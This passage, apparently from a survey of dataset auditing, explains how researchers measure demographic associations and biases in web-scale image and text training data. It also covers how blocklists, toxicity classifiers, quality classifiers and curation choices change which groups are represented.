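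Δ = (share in the selected images − share in the whole dataset) / share in the whole dataset

They also used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a group i and a topic t occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

Suppose a dataset has a million images, each showing one person. A group appears in 40,000 of them (4%), and 2,000 images have captions that mention crime. If the two were unrelated, about 80 of those 2,000 images would show the group. Suppose 240 do. The group's share of the images whose captions mention crime is then 12%, so Δ is (12 − 4) / 4 = 2, or +200%. The PMI is log(0.00024 / (0.04 × 0.002)) = log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms.

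Both formulas use the same ratio, here 3, and PMI is log(1 + Δ). PMI is convenient for ranking many topics because it gives proportional rises and falls scores of the same size. A topic that appears three times as often scores +1.10, and one that appears a third as often scores −1.10. Neither formula measures how common the combination is. In the example, the ratio is 3 even though 99.4% of the group's images have nothing to do with crime.

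### Crime and sentiment

In LAION-400M the results for crime captions were as follows. The last column is calculated from the relative changes.

| Group | Relative change | PMI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men | +57% | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.25 |

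The percentage changes are hard to compare across rows because a group's largest possible increase depends on its starting share. A group that starts with half of the images can't increase its share by more than 100%, while one that starts with 2% could increase its share by 4,900%. The change for men is therefore large, even though it looks modest beside the one for Middle Eastern people.

Some of the excess may come from the method. The word list includes "assault", "battery" and "warrant", which also appear in captions about assault rifles, artillery batteries and warrant officers, so pictures of soldiers could be inflating the figures for men and for Middle Eastern people. A caption containing "arrest" may describe the police officer. And if the classifier labels people as Middle Eastern because of military dress or a desert background, it will create part of the association it is supposed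 to measure. The 648 validation images were not drawn from the crime captions, so accuracy on them doesn't rule this out. Any audit of this kind could include a hand check of a few hundred flagged images with little extra work. Even if a caption has nothing to do with crime, though, a model trained on the pair still learns from its words and picture together.

Sentiment followed a similar pattern. The researchers scored captions with VADER, a program that adds up positive and negative words, and ignored captions that scored zero. Of the remaining captions, 33% were negative for images of men and 21% for images of women. Captions for images of Middle Eastern people were negative more often than those for any other ethnic group, at 40%. But the hate-speech detector that Birhane and colleagues had used on LAION's captions gave higher scores to images of women than to images of men, and many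 of the highest scores went to sexual content. An auditor who had only the sentiment scores would have concluded that the dataset treats women better.

To look for unanticipated associations, the researchers had a model describe every person and used sparse autoencoders, small networks that pick out recurring themes, to sort the descriptions. They ranked 2,392 topics by PMI for each combination of gender and ethnicity. Firearms and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and pregnancy and beauty pageants for White women. Some results needed interpreting. The Java programming language ranked high for Southeast Asians because of the island of Java, and "curling" for Black women probably refers to hair. The method also relies on fair descriptions, but these were skewed, with crime words appearing about twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for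 White people.

### From the dataset to the model

An association in the data matters most if models pick it up. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether models pick up gender associations, using words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they looked at images with that word in the caption that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured the word's gender association in models.

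For CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M, the leaning was

d = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, they used prompts such as "a picture of a sailor" to collect up to 100 usable images per word, then counted the women in them.

They then fitted a straight line to the points, one for each word. R² measures how well the line fits, as the fraction of the variation between words that it accounts for. For one set of 2,261 words, R² was 0.71 when they tested a CLIP model with pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with pictures from two other collections. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The researchers summarize these results by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from the data.

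The 60–70% in that summary is an R², which measures how well the data predict which words lean further than others. It is not the share of the bias that comes from the data. Suppose women appear in 60%, 50% and 40% of the training images for three jobs, and a generator produces women in 50%, 30% and 10% of its pictures of those jobs. The three points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, even though the generator has doubled the differences between the jobs and shifted all three towards men.

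Several things could explain the unpredicted 30–40%. Words can acquire a gender leaning indirectly from other words, so "surgeon" can pick up a male leaning from "hospital director" even in captions without a picture of a man. The relationship may be curved, although fitting curves raised R² by only one to three points. Stable Diffusion also seems to push moderate leanings towards the extremes, and it mostly produced men for many words that appear mainly with women in the data. Label errors and the choice of probe pictures add noise.

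The prediction was also weakest for crime words and ethnicity, where it would be most useful. Nearly all of the 59 crime words tested leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned male in the data was a poor guide to how strongly it did so in CLIP. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the role words appeared with people who were not White. The +206% for Middle Eastern people therefore describes the dataset, and this study doesn't establish how much of it carries over to a model.

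Good prediction also doesn't prove that these particular images caused the bias. A causal link is very plausible for the CLIP models, which were trained on this dataset. But Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, and the counts from LAION-400M predicted its biases about as well. Counts from any large web collection with the same stereotypes might have predicted them too. To prove causation, researchers would have to change how often women appear with certain words, train a new model from scratch, and check whether its bias changes by the expected amount.

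### Counting and searching text

Auditors of text datasets have no faces to classify, so they examine web addresses and words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) does this for C4, the 365 million English web pages on which Google trained its T5 language models. The largest source is Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, which means much of the text of those patents is probably machine-translated.

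In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built two tools for running the same analyses on any large text collection and tried them on ten. One counts items by splitting the collection among many processors and adding up their results. When there are too many different items to hold in memory, it stores a short code for each one, though two items may occasionally share a code. The other tool is a search index that finds every document containing a given phrase.

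Counting what a web-scale dataset contains is cheap. Tallying the source websites in C4 took under six minutes and cost about 90 cents on a rented machine with 224 processors. The most expensive analysis, measuring the sentiment of sentences that mention demographic groups, took nearly 12 hours and cost $110. All the analyses together took about 47 hours and cost $443, excluding the search index, which can take days to build for the largest collections and is costly to keep running.

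The number of duplicates affects how to interpret the other counts. About half of the captions in LAION-2B are duplicates, and "Front Cover" appears a million times. A model is trained on every copy, so an auditor predicting its behaviour should count them all. An auditor who wants to know how many different portrayals of a group exist should count each only once. A random 1% sample would hardly reveal the duplication, since it includes both copies of a duplicated item only once in 10,000 cases.

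### Mentions of groups and dialects

The simplest way to audit how text portrays a group is to find the group's name and score the words around it. Dodge and colleagues first asked a question-answering model built on T5 questions it had no information to answer, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Across 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" was among those the model treated most favourably and "Arab" among the least. They then looked at C4, where 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the choice of sources matters. However, the study compared only two groups, chosen because the model treated them so differently, so it is weak evidence of a general link between sentiment in the data and bias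 in the model.

Elazar and colleagues found neutral or mildly positive sentiment in sentences about most groups across the collections they tested, but sentences about Black people were more negative in every collection. An earlier analysis of one of these collections, which scored only the words most often found near each term instead of whole sentences, found mildly negative sentiment for most groups. The overall level of sentiment evidently depends on the method, so comparing groups scored in the same way is safer than relying on the level itself.

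Word matching also produces errors. "Black" is one of the 500 most common words in LAION-2B's captions, where it often describes objects. A list of offensive terms flagged 17% of the documents in a collection of academic papers, a larger share than in any of the web collections. The search index finds only exact matches, so it misses misspellings and any passage that describes a group without naming it.

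Newer audits try to catch more references to people and groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) combines a program that recognises personal names with lists of nationalities and gender identities from Wikidata, a public database, and drops ambiguous terms. In 102,727 web documents, it found 70,925 sentences that mention gender but only 9,975 that mention a part of the world. That is an average of fewer than 600 sentences for each of 17 regions, enough to compare large regions but not to study rare topics within a small one.

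A dialect can be under-represented even when its speakers' country is mentioned often. An auditor can make a first estimate of a dialect's share by counting spelling variants such as "color" and "colour", though spelling won't distinguish Nigerian English from British English, for example. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) measures the prevalence of American English in the data for the main and later phases of training, then traces the imbalance into the text that models write.

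### Places, and what a sample missed

It is hard to determine where web text comes from. Dodge and colleagues looked up where the pages at 175,000 web addresses from C4 were hosted. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many as the United States, or roughly 27 pages. But a Nigerian newspaper may well rent space on a server in Virginia, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

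In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) inferred each page's region from clues in its web address, such as the country ending ".de". They processed all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections for training language models. For 74% of the documents, the address contained no usable clue. For the rest, the inferred region often conflicted with other evidence. Even the most confident labels matched the server's country only 22% of the time and the region declared by the page 41% of the time. The largest combination of language and region was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because many British sites end in ".uk", while most American ones end in ".com", which reveals no country.

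Al Ghussin and colleagues also tried to sort the text into 14 cultural categories, such as values, knowledge and social relations. Two people assigned 100 topics to these categories, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25), and the automatic labels matched their final agreed labels in 22% of cases. The researchers therefore treat the category results as exploratory.

An earlier version of the audit used about a fiftieth of the English text and counted a region as covered in a category if it had at least 50 documents. Several regions seemed to have gaps, and the Caribbean fell short in every category. In the full scan, all 266 combinations of region and category passed. The researchers had kept the threshold at 50 for the smaller sample, which was like requiring about 2,500 English documents in the full dataset. The sample itself was not skewed against the Caribbean. Auditors working from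 a sample can avoid this error by scaling the threshold down or comparing shares instead.

Fifty documents out of 30.9 billion is also a very low threshold, and a count doesn't show who wrote them. In 34% of the nearly 6,000 language-region combinations that the researchers studied in detail, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 combinations, every document came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm filled with machine translation.

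## Checking what filters remove

C4, FineWeb and LAION-400M contain only the data their makers kept after discarding much of what they collected. An auditor can't tell by counting the contents of the finished dataset whether a filter removed text about one group more often than text about another, so checking a filter has to start from the unfiltered collection.

### From a web crawl to a training set

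A web crawl collects articles and conversations, but also menus, error messages, computer code, pornography and the same privacy notice from thousands of sites. C4 started as one month of Common Crawl, in which Dodge and colleagues counted 1.1 billion English pages. Simple rules, such as dropping pages with fewer than five sentences, cut that number to 395 million. A filter for forbidden words then removed 30 million more, which made up 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the remaining text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

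Word blocklists like this one remove any page or sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the context. Toxicity classifiers score passages by how likely they are to be abusive and remove those above a chosen score. They learn from examples people have labelled, so they can pick up those people's prejudices. Quality classifiers learn to distinguish a favoured source, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, and remove pages that are too unlike the source. For captioned images, the usual filter, which LAION used, is a minimum CLIP score for how well the caption matches the picture.

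Developers also remove duplicates, a seemingly neutral step that can change each group's share of the data. If 200 news sites carry the same agency report about a crime by an immigrant, removing duplicates leaves one copy, which then has no more weight than a single post by an immigrant about gardening. A group that appears mostly on copied pages will make up a smaller share of the data, which can help or harm that group.

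### How to audit a filter

The audit has four steps:

1. Mark every mention of the chosen groups in the unfiltered data, using a tool with known error rates.
2. Run one filter at the threshold the developer intends to use, and record what it removes.
3. Compare the removal rates across groups, and calculate each group's share before and after.
4. Draw a random sample of the removed items for each group, and have people judge whether each item should have gone, without seeing the filter's scores.

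A group's new share depends on how much of its material the filter keeps, compared with how much it keeps overall:

share after = share before × (fraction of the group's items kept / fraction of all items kept)

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a collection, and a filter keeps 30% of all items but only 20% of the group's. The group's share falls to 2% × 20/30, or about 1.3%. If the filter had kept 30% of the group's items, the share would have stayed at 2%, but the group would still have lost 70% of its examples. An audit should therefore report counts as well as shares.

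Unequal removal rates don't prove that a filter is making mistakes. If one group appears more often in pornography or spam, even a perfect filter will remove a larger share of the text that mentions it. Auditors have to read the removed items to find out whether the filter is wrong. If 10% of the removed items about one group are harmless, and 60% of those about another, the filter's removals are much less accurate for the second group.

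Filters also interact. A quality classifier that runs after a blocklist processes only what the blocklist left, so the auditor should repeat the comparison for the whole sequence of filters.

### Seven filters on the same text

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and identifies eight ways of keeping harmful text out of training data, including blocklists, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers, lists of banned websites and unspecified company safety policies. Developers have become less open about how they filter harmful text. Some earlier teams published their filtering code, but recent reports tend to give the subject only a sentence or two, and those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 described no such filtering.

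They then tested seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 web pages each, all from August 2024. Software found people's names and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people, which supplied their gender and origin. The researchers' "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions of people, 21.5% of which were of women.

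The first four columns of figures show the percentage of sentences that each filter removed. The last is calculated from those rates.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual-word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
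| Profanity-check classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 21.4% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier (web text) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The last column is approximate because it applies removal rates for sentences to counts of people. One sentence can name several people, so the true shares could differ somewhat.

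The sexual-word blocklist removed sentences about Western women at almost twice the rate of those about Western men, but it removed so little overall that women's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The quality classifier trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted raised women's share by more than three points, while removing a third of the mentions of women. By the same approximation, the blocklist removed about 1,100 mentions of women and the quality classifier about 9,100. A developer who looked only at shares would conclude that the quality classifier was good for women.

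Some of the blocklist's effect on women is probably intended. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in sentences that the blocklists or toxicity classifiers flagged, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but it leaves less text about those women.

The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The quality classifiers could not replace either filter. The one trained on web text kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so it made the remaining text slightly more toxic on average.

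The test only covers people well known enough to be in the database. The database was built from Wikidata and contains more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. A filter could treat ordinary people, or groups mentioned without a name, differently.

### What human readers would have kept

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a June 2026 follow-up by Stranisci and other colleagues, searched for words describing groups as well as names. It tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a deployed chatbot's inputs and outputs. The sexual-word blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

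These rates are far higher than for ordinary web text because, according to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. This selection can create a gap between groups even when there was none. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention one group, 1,000 mention another, and the blocklist flags 10 of each. If the other filters flag 10 more sentences that mention the first group but only three more that mention the second, the blocklist's rate among flagged sentences is 50% for the first group and 77% for the second, although it flagged 1% of all the sentences for each group.

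The published figures also don't quite fit a sample in which every sentence had at least one flag. In that case, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100%, but they total 77%. The blocklist may well remove transgender mentions more often, but we can't tell from these percentages by how much.

People also read the flagged text as part of the audit, a step most other audits leave out. Two linguistics students interning on the project judged 500 sentences by weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. In one case, a toxicity classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information or expressed a political view.

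The 88.5% probably overstates how often the filters are wrong. The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample likely under-represented clear-cut abuse that every system would catch. Two students also can't represent the groups concerned, and they agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46). A developer would get a more useful figure from a random sample of what its own filter removes, read by more people, including members of the affected groups.

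The filters also let through text that the students would have removed, such as advertisements for cannabis sweets and webcam pornography. A blocklist can easily miss advertisements, because advertisers know which words to avoid, and still remove text by doctors, who have no reason to avoid those words.

### C4's blocklist and African American Language

The best-known example of a filter's side effects comes from Dodge and colleagues' 2021 audit of C4. C4's makers filtered pages with a blocklist originally written to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

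Only 31% of the removed pages were largely sexual, and many of the others were about medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were harmless, some of them about same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was therefore sexual or offensive text that the list's users wanted to remove, but the mistakes disproportionately affected text about gay and lesbian people.

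In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended this research to 12 training collections. They studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. Documents classified as African American Language by the same method made up less than 0.2% of every collection, and only 0.007% of one called RedPajama. The study's counts for C4 roughly confirm the earlier result. The blocklist removed 37% of the documents classified as African American Language, cutting their number from 447,032 to 280,604, compared with 8% of all documents.

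They also tested 16 newer filters, which used models to judge language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen scored African American Language lower than White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans, and so were more likely to remove African American Language. Perhaps surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had learned what good text looks like partly from Wikipedia.

The result for the 16 filters is weaker than it looks because the dialect labels are unreliable. The test used documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. But when three speakers of the dialect read a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of the documents rated between 80% and 90%, and 23% of those rated higher. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter should remove. If the documents in the filter test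 were similar, much of the apparent bias against the dialect may be the filters correctly removing such text. The documents classified as African American Language were also about a third shorter, which could have lowered their scores.

Changing the filters would not be enough to represent the dialect well. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts containing its features were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, and others were machine-generated. Most of the 16 filters gave their highest scores to transcripts of real conversations, but few such transcripts are available online. A developer who wants natural examples will probably have to work with speakers to collect them.

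### What quality classifiers reward

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random pages in Common Crawl by the words they contained. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a replica and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Each article's score was the estimated probability that it was high quality, and they compared each school's average score with facts about its area.

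Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor made only a small difference on its own. For example, doubling local home values added about one percentage point to a school's score when the other factors were held constant. But the researchers' estimates imply a combined gap of about 11 points between a school in a fully rural area and one in a fully urban area with home values four times as high and a share of graduates 40 percentage points higher. All the factors they measured explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

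The subject of an article could affect its score much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The classifier also gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, so a high score did not indicate accuracy. It measured resemblance to the favoured sources, and gave lower scores to people who write about other subjects or in another style.

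*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found similar side effects in tests of ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. One filter, a set of simple rules developed for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors' pages. Pages about visual work often contain little more than product names and pictures. The same filter removed 31% of English pages linked to Eastern Asia and 26% of those linked to Northern Europe. Filters meant to keep only English can also remove English text from countries where websites mix languages.

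According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), these classifiers help because they remove the worst pages, not because the pages they keep resemble the favoured source. They can also give too much weight to irrelevant features such as text length. If removing the worst pages is what helps, a mild cut-off that removes obvious junk and leaves most dialects and subjects alone may provide much of the benefit. An audit could test this by comparing each group's share of the data and model performance at several cut-offs.

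### Filters for images

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter based on match scores on CommonPool, a research collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The standard setting, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, was more likely to remove data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce, and the filter made them scarcer, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". This is probably because CLIP, the model that scored the pairs, was trained on English captions, so it may give low scores to accurate captions about things that were rare in its training data. An earlier filter meant to remove sexual images had left large numbers of them in the collection.

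Other filters are meant to select attractive pictures. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores each image based on ratings from people, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected this way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.2 billion images that had scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000, or one in 1,900, reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

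Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than others to score at least 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The selected images included 15,706 with "woman" or "women" in the caption, 102 with "gay", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary". A higher selection rate isn't necessarily good for women, because if the predictor mainly selects images that present them as attractive subjects, a generator trained on those images will learn to portray women that way.

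Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. No image from the museum's African, Egyptian or Islamic departments reached 6.5. But only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did, so the gap between cultures is probably due in part to the predictor scoring photographs of objects low. The researchers link the predictor's biases to the people who supplied its ratings, mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

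Testing these scorers for bias is harder than it seems. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) made the skin in portraits slightly lighter or darker, changed nothing else, and compared the scores. On 54 computer-generated portraits, the LAION predictor appeared to strongly favor darker skin. Keeping the highest-scoring of four generated candidates would shift the skin tone of the selected images by about one step on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

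On photographs of 210 real people, the preference reversed and was six to seven times weaker, and the shift in selected skin tone almost disappeared. The predictor mainly gave lower scores to altered photographs, whether the skin had been lightened or darkened. Altering the background by the same amount lowered scores about as much. Generated faces are easier to produce in matched sets, but an auditor who had tested only those would have got both the size and the direction of the bias wrong.

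This result doesn't show that the scorers are unbiased. The test made only small changes in skin lightness and left hair and facial features the same. On real photographs, two of the other three scorers did shift the selected skin tone slightly. Xu also cites a 2026 audit in which Abdel Magid and colleagues compared images of people from different ethnic groups and found that two of the same scorers ranked White people highest. An auditor should use real photographs where possible, and test whole appearances as well as single features.

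### The case for filtering, and its price

Some material must be removed even if that changes each group's share of the data. LAION-5B became unavailable in December 2023 after researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it. Filtering toxic text also has a measurable benefit. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models produced more toxic text as the toxic share of their training data rose from zero to 20%, when the researchers took no other steps to prevent it.

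The same study found that methods later applied to reduce toxic output worked better on a model whose training data had been 10% toxic than on one trained only on clean data. A plausible explanation is that a model needs examples of abusive text to recognise what it should avoid. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier research consistent with this, which found that removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at detecting toxicity. A developer who plans further training for safety may therefore need less filtering than one who releases a model without it.

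Filtering can also raise a model's test scores while making the model worse for some users. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which keeping only images with English captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but harmed models' cultural understanding and their performance for under-represented income groups.

How much harm a filter's mistakes do depends on how much harmless text about a group remains. Suppose a blocklist removes 1,000 sentences about a group, of which readers judge 700 abusive and 300 harmless. If the collection started with 100,000 harmless sentences about the group, losing 300 hardly matters, and removing the abuse is well worth it. If it started with only 2,000, the filter has removed 15% of the harmless sentences the model could have learned from. It then makes more sense for people to review the 1,000 flagged sentences, which would take less than three hours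 at ten seconds each.

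## Why small curated datasets carry different biases

Reviewing flagged sentences by hand avoids a filter's crudest mistakes. Many teams go further and build a curated dataset, in which people, or models acting for them, choose, write or label the items to a stated standard. Such a dataset can leave out most of the web's slurs, spam and stereotyped captions, but it instead reflects the habits and circumstances of a few people and places. It is also often too small to show which groups it serves badly.

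A web crawl contains text by millions of people, and some of their quirks cancel out. In a set of 1,000 examples, one supplier may provide a third of the items and one person may label a quarter of them, so a single habit can affect hundreds of examples.

### What 50 examples can show

Suppose a dataset describes 1,000 people, and one group's share is 5%, or 50 people. If a model gets five of them wrong, its measured error rate for the group is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. These limits come from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit a sample:

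[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The range narrows slowly as the group grows:

| People in the group | Errors | Plausible true error rate | Highest plausible rate if there are no errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 2 | 3% to 33% | 15% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% | 6% |
| 200 | 20 | 7% to 15% | 1.5% |
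| 950 | 95 | 8% to 12% | 0.3% |

A model could therefore get all 50 people right in a test and still get 6% of the group wrong once deployed. Checks of a group's labels have the same limits.

A small dataset contains even fewer people from each intersection of groups. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and four age bands make 56 combinations, so 1,000 people spread evenly would put about 18 in each. Real datasets are less even. If an ethnic group makes up 1% of the population and an age band 15%, a random sample of 1,000 will include on average 0.75 women who belong to both, and nearly half of such samples will include none.

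Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% for all 56 combinations, with 18 people in each. By chance alone, five or six combinations will show an error rate of 22% or more, and about eight will show no errors. An auditor who reports the worst or best combination will probably be reporting noise. This is another reason to name the important combinations in advance and recruit extra people for them.

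Several items from one person add less information than the same number of items from different people. If 50 people each supply six photographs, and a model that fails on one photograph of a person usually fails on the rest, the 300 photographs provide little more information about the group than one photograph per person would. Auditors should therefore count people as well as items, and keep all of a person's items in the same set when they split data into training and test sets.

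### One hospital, one country

Curators often use the data that is easiest to get. A hospital has its own scans and permission to use them, and a university has its own students. The resulting dataset can be large and carefully prepared but still cover only one place.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) examines four datasets used in much of the research on reading chest X-rays with AI. Each contains between 112,000 and 377,000 images but comes from a single hospital or health system, three in the United States and one in Spain. One includes only adults. Another comes from intensive care, so its patients are sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. Researchers have also found that public datasets like these under-represent children, older people and minorities.

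Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of model on each collection and tested them on the other three. The models performed substantially worse outside the source hospital, and also did worse for the less common age and sex groups. A hospital that tested a model only on its own patients, without separating the results by age and sex, would not easily have noticed either problem.

More careful labelling doesn't fix this. Software produced most of the labels in these collections from doctors' reports, and it could label "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as pneumonia. Collections that experts labelled by hand are more reliable, but they often have fewer than 1,000 images and cover only certain diseases. A buyer may therefore have to choose between reliable labels and enough patients.

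### Choosing the clearest examples

Curators prefer clear examples because annotators agree on them and models learn from them quickly, but the model also has to work for people whose cases are unclear. For example, a skin clinic might keep only sharp photographs with an obvious diagnosis. If the diagnosis is less often obvious on dark skin because doctors have seen fewer such cases, this rule will remove a larger share of dark-skinned patients, even though skin colour isn't one of its criteria.

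Datasets made up mostly of clear cases can be misleading, as in breast cancer screening. Most women screened are healthy and the signs of cancer are often subtle, but many public collections contain mostly obvious, biopsy-confirmed cancers. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, cite an earlier project whose models achieved an AUC of 0.905 on one small curated collection, but at most 0.62 on real screening exams from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

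They then tested whether adding confirmed cases from elsewhere would help. The Canadian dataset had 5,997 exams, and doctors had found only 149 of them suspicious. A model trained on this data alone had an AUC of 0.737 on held-out Canadian patients. Adding abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, an American one, or both reduced the AUC to between 0.620 and 0.644.

The main reason may be where the added cases came from rather than how clear they were. Every normal exam in the training data came from Canada, while nearly all the abnormal ones now came from other machines. A model could do well in training by learning to recognise foreign images instead of cancer, which would not help it detect cancer in Canadian patients. The training method made this worse because it fixed the number of abnormal exams in each batch, so foreign cases displaced the few Canadian ones. Adding normal exams from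 the same foreign hospitals would have made the test fairer, but neither collection had any. The study did not compare groups of women, so it shows a general risk of combining curated datasets but does not prove discrimination.

### Can a model tell where an image came from?

The researchers tested this explanation with a dataset recognition test, in which a classifier tries to identify each image's source, much as Shen and colleagues' classifier told hospitals' records apart. If the sources were random samples of the same population, the classifier's accuracy on new images could be no better than chance, which is 33% for three equal sources. In the mammogram test, it separated the three sources almost perfectly, although all the images had been prepared the same way. Rafferty and Rajan got nearly perfect results with the four chest X-ray collections.

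Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced the test in 2011, when image datasets were small by today's standards. It measures how well a classifier can tell which dataset an image came from. Bigger and more varied datasets have not made this much harder. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) mixed images from three large general collections and trained a classifier to identify the source of each image. It was right 84.7% of the time, and a network with only 7,000 parameters was right 72.4% of the time. As a check, they split one dataset at random into pretend datasets, and the classifier could not learn any difference that held for new images.

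A classifier's high accuracy at identifying which dataset an image came from doesn't show that the datasets picture different people or things. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 people who tried the same task were right only 45.4% of the time. The researchers suspected that the classifiers were detecting traces of the images' original resolution, which survive resizing. So they gave trained classifiers meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the three datasets. The classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to that dataset.

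Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the real images into three clusters by content, without using labels for which dataset each came from. The clusters matched the true sources only 47% of the time, and they conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the classifier's results suggest. That conclusion is probably too strong, because clustering separates images by their largest differences, such as animals from buildings, and could easily miss that one dataset has somewhat more of certain scenes. A simple classifier trained on the same content descriptions, with the sources labeled, was right 67% of the time.

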